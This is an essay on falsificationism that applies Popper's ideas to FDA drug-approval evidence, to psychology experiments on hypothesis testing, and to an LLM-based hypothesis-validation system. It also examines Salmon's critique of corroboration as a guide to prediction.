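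Predicting how much a patient will benefit also requires a theory. Suppose, using invented figures, that spironolactone prevents 30 per cent of deaths from heart failure in every kind of patient. It would then cut the risk of dying from heart failure within two years by 12 percentage points for a patient whose risk was 40 per cent, but by only 3 points for a patient whose risk was 10 per cent. If weak kidneys and a lack of blood tests gave the second patient a 4 per cent chance of dying from high potassium caused by the drug, it would be more likely to kill her than to save her. Under Senn's assumption of additivity, the drug would cut both patients' risk by the same number of points. A single average from a trial is consistent with either assumption.

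### What a drug regulator requires

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the law requires it to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective. FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), quotes the legal definition: the evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, and experts must be able to conclude from it that "the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have" under the conditions on its label. That conclusion is about future patients, so refuting the hypothesis that the treatments had the same effect on a trial's patients is not enough to establish it.

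The FDA traditionally relied on two trials, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, two of its leaders announced that one trial would be the default (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Martin Makary, the commissioner, resigned in May. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from policies Makary had issued in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). Diamantas's own resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

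The agency's June draft guidance is therefore a more reliable source for its position than the February article, though it is not binding. Under the draft, the agency would accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, but generally only if the trial is highly persuasive or the confirmatory evidence is strong. Strong confirmatory evidence would normally come from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Relying on one study is not new in practice. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug's approval was one.

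One argument for a second trial is arithmetical. Prasad and Makary explain that an inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). They think this protection matters less now that companies understand what their drugs do in the body and seldom test inert substances. The table shows how much the value of a second trial depends on how often inert substances are tested. It gives the share of successful drugs that are in fact useless, assuming that each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works.

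| Drugs tested that really work | Useless, if one trial is required | Useless, if two are required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.7% | 0.08% |

The FDA draft makes the same point, and warns that the usual significance level may be too lenient for a single trial if scientists do not understand the disease or the drug well. That caution seems justified, because the drugs in CAST affected the heartbeat as doctors expected but still killed patients. Prasad and Makary allow for such cases by saying the agency may ask for more trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measures a stand-in for what patients care about.

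The figure of 6 in 10,000 accounts only for chance. Both trials can still mislead if they share a flaw, such as poor blinding. The draft therefore notes that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because an unnoticed flaw is less likely to affect both. A follower of Popper could agree, since the hypothesis would have survived tests that rely on different auxiliary assumptions.

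Under the draft, companies should also enrol the kinds of people who will take the drug, and exclude patients only for a scientific reason. Including older patients, or patients on other medicines, creates more opportunities to refute the theory that all the participants respond alike. This is a better justification than the belief in representative samples that Senn rejected, since the participants are still not a random sample.

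Sometimes the agency lets a company rely on such a theory instead of running a full set of new trials. For example, it may accept from adult trials that a drug works in children if there is evidence that the disease, the drug's behaviour in the body and the response to treatment are similar in both groups. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), another draft guidance, describes a way to adjust how much the adult results count. Statisticians use them to set the prior probabilities for a trial in children, then update those probabilities with the children's results. Supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, used this method. Reviewers judged that type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children but has a similar underlying biology. Under the draft, companies should also simulate what would happen if the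 children's data conflicted with the adults', including the case where the drug does nothing for children. So the agency wants both positive evidence for the theory and an assessment of the consequences if it is wrong.

### Approval as a decision

In a Bayesian trial, the criterion for success often has the form

P(*d* > *a*) > *c*,

where *d* is the size of the drug's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and *c* is the probability that the agency wants before it will conclude that the drug works. The FDA draft describes two ways of choosing *c* that a falsificationist would regard very differently. One is to set *c* so that a useless drug would pass no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. The probability then works like a score in an ordinary significance test, and a follower of Popper can accept the result as a refutation of "this drug is useless". The other is to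 take the probability at face value, so that 0.98 means a 2 per cent chance that the drug is ineffective. Popper could not accept this, because it makes the evidence a reason for thinking the hypothesis probable.

Showing that a drug works is not enough for approval. The agency must also judge that its benefits outweigh its risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, the agency may tolerate more doubt about whether a drug works. The Bayesian draft mentions that one could build such considerations into the criterion by minimizing expected loss. In the simplest version, if *p* is the probability that the drug works, approval is the better choice when

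*p* × (loss from refusing a useful drug) > (1 − *p*) × (loss from approving a useless one).

If approving a useless drug is nine times as bad as refusing a useful one, *p*, the probability that the drug is useful, must exceed 0.9 to justify approval. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it need only exceed 0.5. No trial can measure how bad each mistake would be, so the agency would have to make a value judgement even with a complete set of results.

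A falsificationist would describe approval as a decision to act on the conjecture that the drug does more good than harm when doctors use it as the label directs. The conjecture has survived severe tests but remains open to refutation. This explains why the agency insists on controls and blinding, and why it can require further safety studies after approval. It also makes sense of demanding stricter tests for riskier drugs, because the severity of a test is a choice. Senn quotes Popper and Miller's remark that people have tested aspirin "countless millions of times", yet it may still have a serious side effect nobody suspects.

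The description explains less convincingly why the agency approves one drug and refuses another. The claim that a drug does more good than harm is also unrefuted when nobody has tested the drug. A follower of Popper will answer that the claim is corroborated only for the approved drug, but corroboration is a record of how a drug has performed so far, and the law requires experts to judge whether it will work. Even if approval is a decision rather than an inference, the agency still needs a reason to expect that a drug that passed its tests will help the next patient.

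## Do people who look for refutations find more errors?

A regulator can make a drug company run trials that might go badly for it, but scientists testing their own ideas usually have no one to make them do this. Popper advised them to try hard to prove themselves wrong. Since 1960, psychologists have studied whether people do this and whether it helps, using puzzles whose answers only the experimenter knows.

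### The triple 2-4-6

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates in London the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, the students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. His rule was that the numbers must increase.

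Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as "numbers increasing by two". They tried triples like 8-10-12, were told each time that the numbers fitted, and announced the wrong rule. Only six students were right at their first announcement, while 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight triples on average before announcing, while the 22 had tried fewer than four. The six had also tried far more triples than the 22 that conflicted with reasons they had written down.

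A student who believes the rule is "increasing by two" could keep testing triples that increase by two indefinitely without discovering the mistake, because they all fit Wason's rule of increasing numbers too. A single test of 1-2-3 would refute the student's rule, because that triple fits only Wason's, but a test of 6-4-2 would not, because it fits neither.

Students did not always change their minds when Wason told them their rule was wrong. In more than half of cases, the next triple they tried still fitted the rejected rule. Three students kept announcing the same rule in different words, which Wason compared to a magician blaming a failed spell on bad pronunciation. One of them first said that the middle number is the mean of the other two, and then that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third.

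He concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs spontaneously, and that the task requires the willingness to attempt refutation that Popper described. He also considered a more charitable explanation, that the students were used to number puzzles with only one right answer. Ten of the 22 got the rule at their second announcement, which suggests that they could eliminate hypotheses once they knew there was more than one to consider. But this explanation does not account for the nine who announced at least one more wrong rule.

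### When a positive test can refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had confused the advice to test cases that your hypothesis says will not fit with Popper's advice to test the cases most likely to prove you wrong. Wason's students ignored the first piece of advice and tested cases they expected to fit, which Klayman and Ha call a positive test strategy. This strategy could never refute a guess like "increasing by two" in Wason's task, but it can refute wrong guesses in other tasks.

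A positive test picks a triple that fits the guess, and refutes the guess if the triple doesn't fit the true rule. A negative test picks a triple that doesn't fit the guess, and refutes the guess if the triple fits the true rule. The table shows what happens to the guess "increasing by two" under different true rules.

| True rule | How the circles lie | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
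|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Guess inside truth | No | Yes, for example 2-4-7 |
| Three even numbers | Circles overlap | Yes, for example 1-3-5 | Yes, for example 4-6-2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Truth inside guess | Yes, for example 1-3-5 | No |
| Increasing by two | Circles coincide | No | No |

(If the circles do not touch at all, every positive test refutes the guess. That cannot happen here if the guess fits 2-4-6, since that triple is in both circles.)

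Wason had chosen a rule that put his students in the first row. People normally do not know which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that they can still work out which kind of test is more promising. Suppose the thing to be explained occurs in a proportion *p* of all cases, and the hypothesis picks out the same proportion, though not exactly the same cases. If *q* is the proportion in both circles, then

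chance that a positive test refutes = (*p* − *q*)/*p*,

chance that a negative test refutes = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p*).

The first is larger whenever *p* is below one half. Suppose a disease affects 1,000 people in a town of 100,000, and a hypothesis about its causes implies that 1,000 particular people should be ill, but only 500 of them are. A researcher who examines one of those 1,000 has a 50 per cent chance of finding a healthy person, and so of refuting the hypothesis. If she examines someone outside the group, her chance of refuting it by finding a patient is 500 in 99,000, or about 0.5 per cent.

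The condition about size matters, and Wason's task does not meet it. The numbers from 1 to 100 form a million possible triples. About 162,000 of them increase, but only 96 increase by two. A student who guessed "increasing by two" would never refute the guess with a positive test, but a random triple that did not fit the guess would refute it about 16 per cent of the time.

Klayman and Ha add that the best test depends on which mistakes matter. Someone hiring staff may care more about avoiding bad recruits than about missing good ones, and can learn most by checking on the people who seemed suitable. With a dangerous infectious disease, looking for missed cases among people who tested negative may be more urgent.

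Their argument seems right, and it fits Popper's favourite example. Eddington looked for a shift in the positions of stars where Einstein's theory predicted one, so the eclipse expedition was a risky positive test. But the argument doesn't fully excuse Wason's students. They had no reason to think their guesses were about as broad as the actual rule, and they could easily have tried a triple that broke the pattern.

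### Telling people to look for refutations

Telling people to look for refutations has had mixed results, even on Wason's own task. *When Falsification Fails*, by Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, describes experiments from 1980 by Ryan Tweney and colleagues in which people told to disconfirm their guesses tried more triples that might do so, but were no better at finding the rule. But Gorman and Gorman found in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984) that people given such instructions solved the problem significantly more often than others.

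*Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2–4–6 Task* (Gorman, Stafford and Gorman, 1987) then used a broader rule, that the three numbers must be different. Instructions to disconfirm no longer helped significantly. People did propose triples that went against their hypotheses, but could not get the information they needed. With numbers from 1 to 100, about 97 per cent of all triples fit this rule, so someone can break one pattern after another and keep being told "yes" unless they think to repeat a number.

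Changing the wording of the task worked much better. Tweney and colleagues told people that there were two rules to find, "Dax" and "Med", and classified every triple as one or the other. Dax was Wason's rule and Med covered everything else, so the answers carried the same information as "yes" and "no". Sixty per cent of people got the Dax rule right at their first announcement. With the harder rule, 88 per cent solved the two-rule version, compared with 21 per cent for the ordinary one. Yet people in Tweney's two-rule experiment tried to disconfirm their hypotheses less often than people who had been told to do so. They mostly ran positive tests of two hypotheses, and a positive test of Med is a way of looking for the limits of Dax.

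*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) randomly divided 180 people into three equal groups. One group was trained to list the properties of 2-4-6, write down the opposite of each, and use the opposites to make new triples. A second group only listed properties, and a third had no training. Within three attempts, 78 per cent of the first group found the rule, compared with 38 and 37 per cent of the other two. The untrained group tried more triples before each announcement of a rule, but more of their triples repeated the same test. This is good evidence that the training helps with Wason's rule. It may help less with rules such as "all different", whose opposite is less obvious than that of "increasing".

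All these puzzles are simple, and the answers are never wrong. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Tweney wanted a task more like research, so in 1978 they built an artificial universe on a computer. It had nine screens containing 27 objects, many with invisible boundaries that deflected moving particles. People could fire particles from any point in any direction, and they tried to work out the laws of motion. Half of them had received extensive instruction in the logic of refutation, but most people looked for confirmation anyway. The few who readily gave up hypotheses that the evidence contradicted ended up further from the laws than when they started.

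Garavan and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger universe of 55 objects and 20 students, mainly from the sciences. They told ten of the students to think of several hypotheses and try to disprove them, and had them practise first on number triples. The other ten could test hypotheses however they liked. After two hours, three tests measured how well the students understood the laws. The students told to disprove their hypotheses did worse overall (p = 0.04), although they said they had followed the advice most of the time.

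One of them came close to a discovery when he correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle. He tried to disprove this by firing a particle through the rectangle from nearby, and nothing happened. But he had fired from inside the invisible boundary, and boundaries deflect only particles that come from outside. After two more shots, he dropped his true hypothesis because of a mistaken auxiliary assumption about where to fire from. Physicists who kept Newton's law when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit avoided this kind of error.

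Garavan and colleagues suggest that the students given instructions gave too much weight to such results. They also think devising disproofs was mentally demanding, and that some students became so intent on it that they forgot they were meant to find the laws. These explanations come from watching the students, not from measurements. With only ten people in each group, the main result could easily fail to repeat, and because the instructions combined two pieces of advice, we can't tell which did the harm. The advice was also cruder than Popper's, since he did not want scientists to reject a theory because of a few stray observations.

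How people respond to an unwelcome result may matter more than whether they were looking for it. In an experiment by Kevin Dunbar, which Garavan and colleagues also describe, 20 people tried to discover how certain genes control others. Their training had led them to expect that the genes switched others on, but the genes actually inhibited them. Everyone got results that did not fit the original idea, usually while trying to confirm it. Those who found the answer had set out to explain the discrepancy. The others stretched the original idea to cover it, and 13 of the 20 still believed that idea at the end.

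### Simulated scientists

People might perform poorly because the advice is hard to follow, not because it is bad advice. Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman avoided that problem by simulating the scientists, in a study described in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026). In their model, artificial agents experiment on an artificial world, form theories to explain the results, and learn from one another. Some agents choose experiments to confirm their theories, some to falsify them, some to settle disagreements between theories, and some at random.

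The modellers judged each theory by how well it described the whole artificial world, not just the results an agent had collected. The agents who chose at random ended up with the best theories. Those who tried to confirm or falsify often had theories that fitted their own data well but misrepresented the rest of the world, because these agents had sampled it too narrowly.

This is a warning for falsificationists, because an experiment chosen to threaten the current theory still depends on that theory and may leave whole regions unexplored. But the measure of success somewhat favours random choice, since random experiments cover the same world on which the modellers then judge the theories. A theory that is right almost everywhere scores well on this measure, whereas someone looking for a universal law would want to know about the one place where it fails. Random experiments are also easy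 to run in a simulation, while a chemist who mixed substances at random would spend most of her budget on mixtures that did nothing. Dubova herself cautions against giving up designed experiments.

### An automated version

Large language models can now propose hypotheses much faster than people can check them. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system built to do the checking. One language-model agent derives a testable implication of a hypothesis and designs an experiment. Another runs the experiment and reports a p-value. In the demonstrations, it did this by writing code to analyse existing data. The system then decides whether to stop or run another test.

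Running test after test until something is significant would normally produce far too many false positives. Huang and colleagues prevent this by turning each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Their formula is

*e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

In their worked example, κ is evidently 0.5, so *e* = 1/(2√*p*). The system multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false positive rate. For a rate of 5 per cent, the product must reach 20.

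It works like betting at fair odds. Someone who starts with £1 and keeps staking all of it on fair bets will have £1 on average, however many bets they make and whenever they stop. Their chance of reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would raise the average above £1. In the example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal.

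| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70 interact physically with parts of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity correlate with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect the pathway? | None obtained | – | – |
| Do rare variants in it go with relevant immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

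The three e-values shown multiply to about 61, twice the published total, so the system seems to have counted the third test as another 0.5. The product is still above 20.

Huang and colleagues tried the system in six domains, including biology, economics and sociology, and report that it kept false positives under control while detecting more true hypotheses than existing methods. It did about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists with PhD-level training, and took a tenth of the time.

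Despite its name, the system tries to refute the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, rather than the main hypothesis that it does. If it succeeds, it counts the main hypothesis as "verified", and otherwise as "unvalidated". When the first test found no physical interaction, the result only halved the running product and did not count as a refutation. A hypothesis whose predictions failed ten times in a row would be in the same category as one that nobody had tested.

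A follower of Popper might still accept the verdict because, as Senn argued about clinical trials, if "ZAP70 has no effect" is false, then ZAP70 has some effect. But this works only if the null hypothesis for each test follows from the main null hypothesis. Huang and colleagues list this as an assumption, and rely on the language models' reasoning and an automated relevance check to satisfy it approximately. The second test in the example probably violates it. ZAP70 and many genes in the interleukin-2 pathway are active in T cells, a type of white blood cell, so their activity would rise and fall together across tissues with the number of T cells, even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. The system could then correctly reject "no correlation" but wrongly report that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, and the 5 per cent limit would not prevent this mistake.

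## Does falsification avoid the problem of justifying inference?

Popper believed he had solved the problem of induction by showing that scientists can test theories without using induction. But people also have to rely on theories' predictions before they can check them. When physicists started the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, they had to predict whether the chain reaction would stay under control. Norton gives the example of climate scientists, who ask governments to act on the prediction that continued emissions will warm the planet further. Popper called the question of which theory to use in such cases the pragmatic problem of induction.

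### Salmon's argument

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon thought Popper's whole case depended on this problem. He first challenged Popper on it at a London conference in 1965. John Watkins, a philosopher in Popper's circle, wrote an answer, and Popper endorsed it. Salmon replied to both in *Rational Prediction* (1981).

He begins with a boy on an aeroplane who is holding a helium balloon. A physicist across the aisle predicted that the balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. A stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that it wouldn't, and lost. People make predictions for different purposes, and here the boy was curious, while the stewardess had to choose a side in a bet. A scientist might also have wanted to test the theory that loose objects always move backwards. In a test, a false prediction can be valuable because it exposes an error, but in a bet it only costs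 money. Salmon's argument concerns predictions that people act on:

1. Reports of past observations imply nothing about the future on their own, so a prediction also needs a general premise.
2. Observations can rule out some general premises by refuting them.
3. Infinitely many unrefuted generalizations remain, and they disagree about the future.
4. A rational prediction therefore requires a rational choice among unrefuted generalizations.
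5. Popper makes that choice by corroboration, which reports only past performance.
6. So he gives no reason to use one unrefuted generalization rather than another for prediction.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that aspirin has relieved every headache for which anyone has ever taken it. Here are two conjectures:

- **Steady:** aspirin always relieves headaches.
- **Midnight:** aspirin relieves headaches until midnight tonight and makes them worse from then on.

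A woman who expects a headache tomorrow can validly deduce from Steady that aspirin will help her, and from Midnight that it will hurt. Both conjectures fit every headache so far, and no test can distinguish them before midnight. If she takes an aspirin tomorrow and it works, she can reject Midnight, but not the similar conjectures that put the change on each later night.

Corroboration does not distinguish between the two conjectures either. Every past success has a probability of 1 under both Steady and Midnight, so by Popper's formula for severity, every test so far has been equally severe for both.

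The same problem arises if we reject Midnight because nothing in the chemistry of aspirin changes at midnight. The evidence for the laws of chemistry also comes from the past, and each of those laws has a rival that changes tonight. Midnight is also needlessly complicated, and Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, notes that a follower of Popper can prefer conjectures that explain things more simply. That is a good reason to prefer Steady as an explanation, but preferring it for prediction also requires some reason to expect the simpler conjecture to be right tomorrow.

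Refutations do not settle what will happen tomorrow either. The trial of encainide and flecainide after heart attacks gave good grounds to reject the claim that these drugs never do worse than a placebo. That claim covers all times, so if it is false it will stay false. But the trial did not refute the claim that, from tomorrow, the drugs will never do worse than a placebo. David Miller quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who says that scientists must be able to infer that a falsifying result will turn up again in future experiments. Miller thinks Popper and his followers answered it long ago. They did answer it for rejecting a law, since one counterexample is enough, but a doctor needs to know whether the drugs will go on killing people.

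### "Nothing else to go on"

Watkins agreed with Salmon that the best theory for a scientist to investigate may not be the best one to act on, partly because some mistakes have worse consequences than others. But Watkins thought that if someone has to act on one of two hypotheses, and the consequences of a mistake don't favour either, it is rational to choose the better corroborated one, "since he has nothing else to go on".

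Salmon pointed out that there are plenty of other ways to choose. The person could toss a coin, or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters. Watkins must have meant that there is no other *rational* basis for the choice, but this assumes that corroboration is a rational basis, which Salmon had questioned. Even if every other method were irrational, corroboration could be irrational too. Salmon seems clearly right here. Watkins's reply also doesn't apply to the aspirin case, because the two conjectures are equally well corroborated. According to Frederick, Watkins later had misgivings about Popper's solution.

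Popper distinguished relying on a theory from preferring it. He said we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true. But since we have to choose, he said, we should prefer the best-tested one, which "appears to be the best so far" in the light of critical discussion. He added that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion.

Salmon asked what the theory was supposed to be best for. It might be the best explanation available, but Popper had said that we cannot use corroboration to predict a theory's future performance. It also doesn't help to say that no method is more rational than science. If a sceptic like Hume is right that every method of prediction is equally unfounded, the same is true of reading fortune cookies.

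Salmon complained that Popper had given no reason at all for the preference. Popper's distinction would be a good answer to someone who refused to act without certainty, but Salmon did not ask for certainty. And if aspirin does turn harmful at midnight, the woman will feel just as ill whether she relied on Steady or merely preferred it.

Popper also tried to set aside the choice of theory and consider only the proposed action. He argued that rational people want their proposals to survive criticism, and that critics will use the best-tested theories they have. Anticipating the question of why critics should use those theories, he answered that choosing to criticize a treatment from the standpoint of modern medicine rather than phrenology, which read people's characters from the shape of their skulls, is itself a practical decision. The same rule therefore applies, and critics should adopt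 methods that have withstood severe criticism. Salmon replied that Popper could not defend his rules by saying they had survived such criticism, because Salmon was still severely criticizing them. Popper's answer also looks much like the circular reasoning Hume found in induction, because it recommends a method for the future based on how well it has done in the past.

### Predictive content and predictive import

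Salmon had written that Watkins's answer gave corroboration "predictive import". Popper objected that only theories have predictive import, not statements about their corroboration. Salmon thought this confused predictive content with predictive import. A statement has predictive content if it implies something about the future. "Aspirin will relieve your headache tomorrow" has predictive content, but "aspirin has passed every test so far" does not. A rule or a request states nothing, so it has no predictive content, but it can have predictive import, meaning a bearing on what happens or on what people predict. Salmon's example is "No smoking, please", which implies nothing about the future but may well keep a room free of smoke.

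Salmon therefore granted Popper that reports of corroboration have no predictive content. But Popper also told people to act on the best corroborated theory, and that instruction has a great deal of predictive import, since it determines which predictions they will use. Salmon wanted a vindication of the instruction, meaning some reason to think that following it suits the purpose of prediction. The gap in Popper's account lies in this instruction. Popper can call corroboration a mere record of past tests without relying on induction, but he cannot use that record to guide action without defending the instruction to do so.

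Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence in the instruction came from his realism. Popper had written that anyone who believes in an external world must believe in regularities, and Salmon took this for a version of the principle that nature is uniform. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), on a website devoted to Popper's philosophy, answers that realism is just another conjecture, which we may keep as long as it withstands criticism. Lester (2005), in *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, adds that observation appears to refute the theory that there are no regularities, but at most it refutes the theory that there have been none so far. Even if we accept that the world is regular, this does not favour Steady over Midnight, because a world in which aspirin changes its effect tonight could still obey exact laws, some of which would mention a date.

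### Justifying a belief without justifying what is believed

Alan Musgrave, another philosopher from Popper's circle, agreed that no evidence can justify a theory, but thought it can be reasonable to believe one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on critical rationalism, he holds that we should believe the theory that has best withstood criticism. Its survival justifies our believing the theory, but not the claim that it is true.

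The apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "belief". In *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’*, Schramm distinguishes the state of believing something from the thing believed. A muddled person can believe two contradictory statements, though they cannot both be true. Believing can be reasonable or unreasonable, and what is believed can be true or false, in any combination. For example, it was presumably reasonable for a physicist in 1800 to believe Newton's law of gravitation, although the law is false.

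Schramm thinks Hume was asking whether people who start from particular observations can reasonably believe a general law. Popper turned this into a question about which statements follow logically from which others and so, in Musgrave's words, changed the subject. Schramm finds the answer to Popper's question trivial, and says that even the philosophers Popper attacked would not have disputed it.

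Musgrave's principle gives the woman with the headache a reason to expect something, which Popper and Watkins failed to do. But it is hard to see how a theory's survival could make it reasonable to believe the theory without counting in favour of its truth. A bribe can give someone a reason to believe that aspirin will work tomorrow, but the woman needs a reason that bears on whether it will. If survival does count in favour of a theory's truth, it is positive support, and Musgrave has accepted a form of induction. Schramm reaches much the same conclusion, arguing that Popper's followers have to choose between Miller's view, which leaves the problem of induction unsolved, and Musgrave's, which amounts to inductivism.

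According to Miller's *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* (2007), Musgrave admits that the case for adopting his own principle is circular, but defends it by saying that any general theory of reasonable belief would face the same objection. Even if he is right, inductivists can fairly ask why circularity should be acceptable here if it was unacceptable when Hume found it in induction.

Volker Gadenne, who also wanted corroboration to guide action, noticed a different problem. Popper's measure rates bold theories highest, and these run the greatest risk of being false. Suppose that "aspirin relieves all pain" and "aspirin relieves headaches" have both passed every test so far. Someone with a headache would be foolish to act on the first rather than the second, because the first could be false even if the second is true, and the second is all she needs. Gadenne therefore separated a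 theory's degree of corroboration from its content. This deals with the problem of boldness, but it doesn't rule out Midnight, which is no bolder than Steady.

### Criticizing proposals instead of theories

Miller thinks that Salmon's criticism is mistaken, but that Popper's own writings partly caused the confusion. In his view, the mistake is to suppose that people act on the basis of theories. Theories eliminate courses of action rather than generate them. For instance, an engineer can use the law of conservation of energy to rule out a perpetual motion machine, but not to decide what to build. The more laws scientists have, the fewer options remain. On Miller's account, a proposal such as taking an aspirin has to survive criticism, but nobody needs a reason to think that any theory is true.

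This describes much engineering well, where people arrive at designs by trial and error and use theory to weed out the hopeless ones. But the woman still has to decide which of the two conjectures to use before she can criticize a proposal to take aspirin or to leave tomorrow's headache untreated. Steady implies that leaving it untreated would be a mistake, because a remedy is available, while Midnight implies that taking aspirin would be a mistake.

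Miller's account of rationality allows her to use either conjecture. He holds that reason neither requires nor forbids anyone to adopt a proposition, and that it is unreasonable only to keep one that has failed to withstand serious criticism. So if she has conjectured that aspirin always works, she may take the tablet. If her neighbour has conjectured that aspirin will turn harmful at midnight, he may refuse it, and Miller cannot call him unreasonable before tomorrow.

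Miller is unusually frank about the difficulty. In a lecture comparing aspirin with mackerel and marmalade macaroons as headache remedies, he says that preferring the remedy that has worked before "looks horribly like an appeal to induction". He can avoid the problem by appealing to biochemistry, but not if thorough tests of both remedies have shown that aspirin clears 99 per cent of headaches and macaroons 2 per cent. He then has difficulty saying why anyone should choose aspirin, because nothing follows from these figures about a particular headache, which might be among the 2 per cent that macaroons cure.

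His tentative answer comes from insurance. A traveller who insures her suitcase against loss can plan as if it will arrive, because she will be compensated if it doesn't. She could instead insure against its safe arrival and plan as if it will get lost, but airlines deliver more suitcases than they lose, so that policy would cost more. If 1 suitcase in 100 goes missing and each policy pays £1,000, an insurer would break even by charging £10 for cover against loss and £990 for cover against safe arrival. A prudent traveller buys the cheaper policy, and therefore assumes that the more frequent outcome will occur. Similarly, a prudent person with a headache assumes that aspirin will work.

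Miller admitted to "grave doubts" about this argument and asked his audience to explain what was wrong with it. One fault is that insurers charge less for cover against loss because they expect airlines to go on losing few suitcases. Without a reason to expect this, they would have no reason to price one policy below the other. The argument therefore still needs induction, even if the insurer does it instead of the traveller. In his later paper on hard questions for Popper's philosophy, Miller calls decisions of this kind perhaps the most difficult question his view faces, and says he has only begun to answer it.

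Frederick concludes that reason equally permits people to act on the best-tested theory or against it, a consequence that Popper tried to avoid. He argues that the advice to act on the best-tested theory makes sense only if one assumes that the theory will go on succeeding, which Popper had said nobody is entitled to infer. The advice also conflicts with Popper's encouragement to scientists to try to refute their best theories, since doing so means attempting something the theory rules out. For example, Frederick says that the best optical theory of Galileo's time ruled out the telescope, but Galileo built one anyway.

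Frederick seems right that Popper's advice is inconsistent with Popper's rejection of induction. Frederick's own position is consistent, but his examples are of people testing a theory, not staking something important on its being false. Galileo had little to lose if his telescope did not work. Frederick also remarks that someone who wants to refute the law of falling bodies has many ways to do it besides jumping out of a tenth-storey window. But the only thing wrong with jumping is that the person would probably die, and Frederick's position gives him no reason to expect that.

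### Is it a mistake to ask for a justification?

Popper's defenders can also reply that Salmon asked for something nobody can provide. The German philosopher Hans Albert argued that every attempt to justify a claim leads to an endless series of reasons, a circular argument, or a point where the person refuses to give further reasons. Suppose someone expects aspirin to work tomorrow because it always has. If we ask why its past success matters, she may say that nature is uniform, and we can then ask for her reason for thinking so. She may answer that expectations of this sort have usually come true, which is circular, or she may stop giving reasons and say that it's obvious.

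Norton explains that Popper recast Hume's circle as a regress because he worried that critics might dismiss a circle as a trick of self-reference, like the paradox "This sentence is false". Albert extends the difficulty from induction to every kind of justification. Lester concludes that science consists of "conjectures all the way down".

If nobody can justify anything, a theory's lack of justification is no criticism of it. Miller therefore proposes replacing the question "Why do you think that?" with "What is wrong with thinking that?" He also argues that the demand for justification fails by its own standard. Traditional rationalists hold that we should accept only what argument or experience justifies, but neither justifies this rule. William Bartley, one of Popper's students, held that being rational means keeping all one's views open to criticism. A person can keep that view open to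 criticism too, so it does not rule itself out.

Miller adds that criticism can succeed where justification fails. An argument that assumes its conclusion does nothing to support it, but someone who assumes a claim and derives a contradiction from it has shown that something is wrong. Similarly, a witness who vouches for his own honesty gives the jury no reason to trust him, but if he contradicts himself, the jury can tell that part of his story is false.

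These arguments do expose a double standard in some criticisms of Popper. A critic who demands an ultimate justification should be ready to produce one for her own view. But Albert's three-way argument applies just as well to "I have a headache now" as to a law about all headaches, so it does not reveal a special problem with induction. It shows that reasons have to stop somewhere, but not that every stopping place is equally good, or that a reason is worthless unless another reason supports it.

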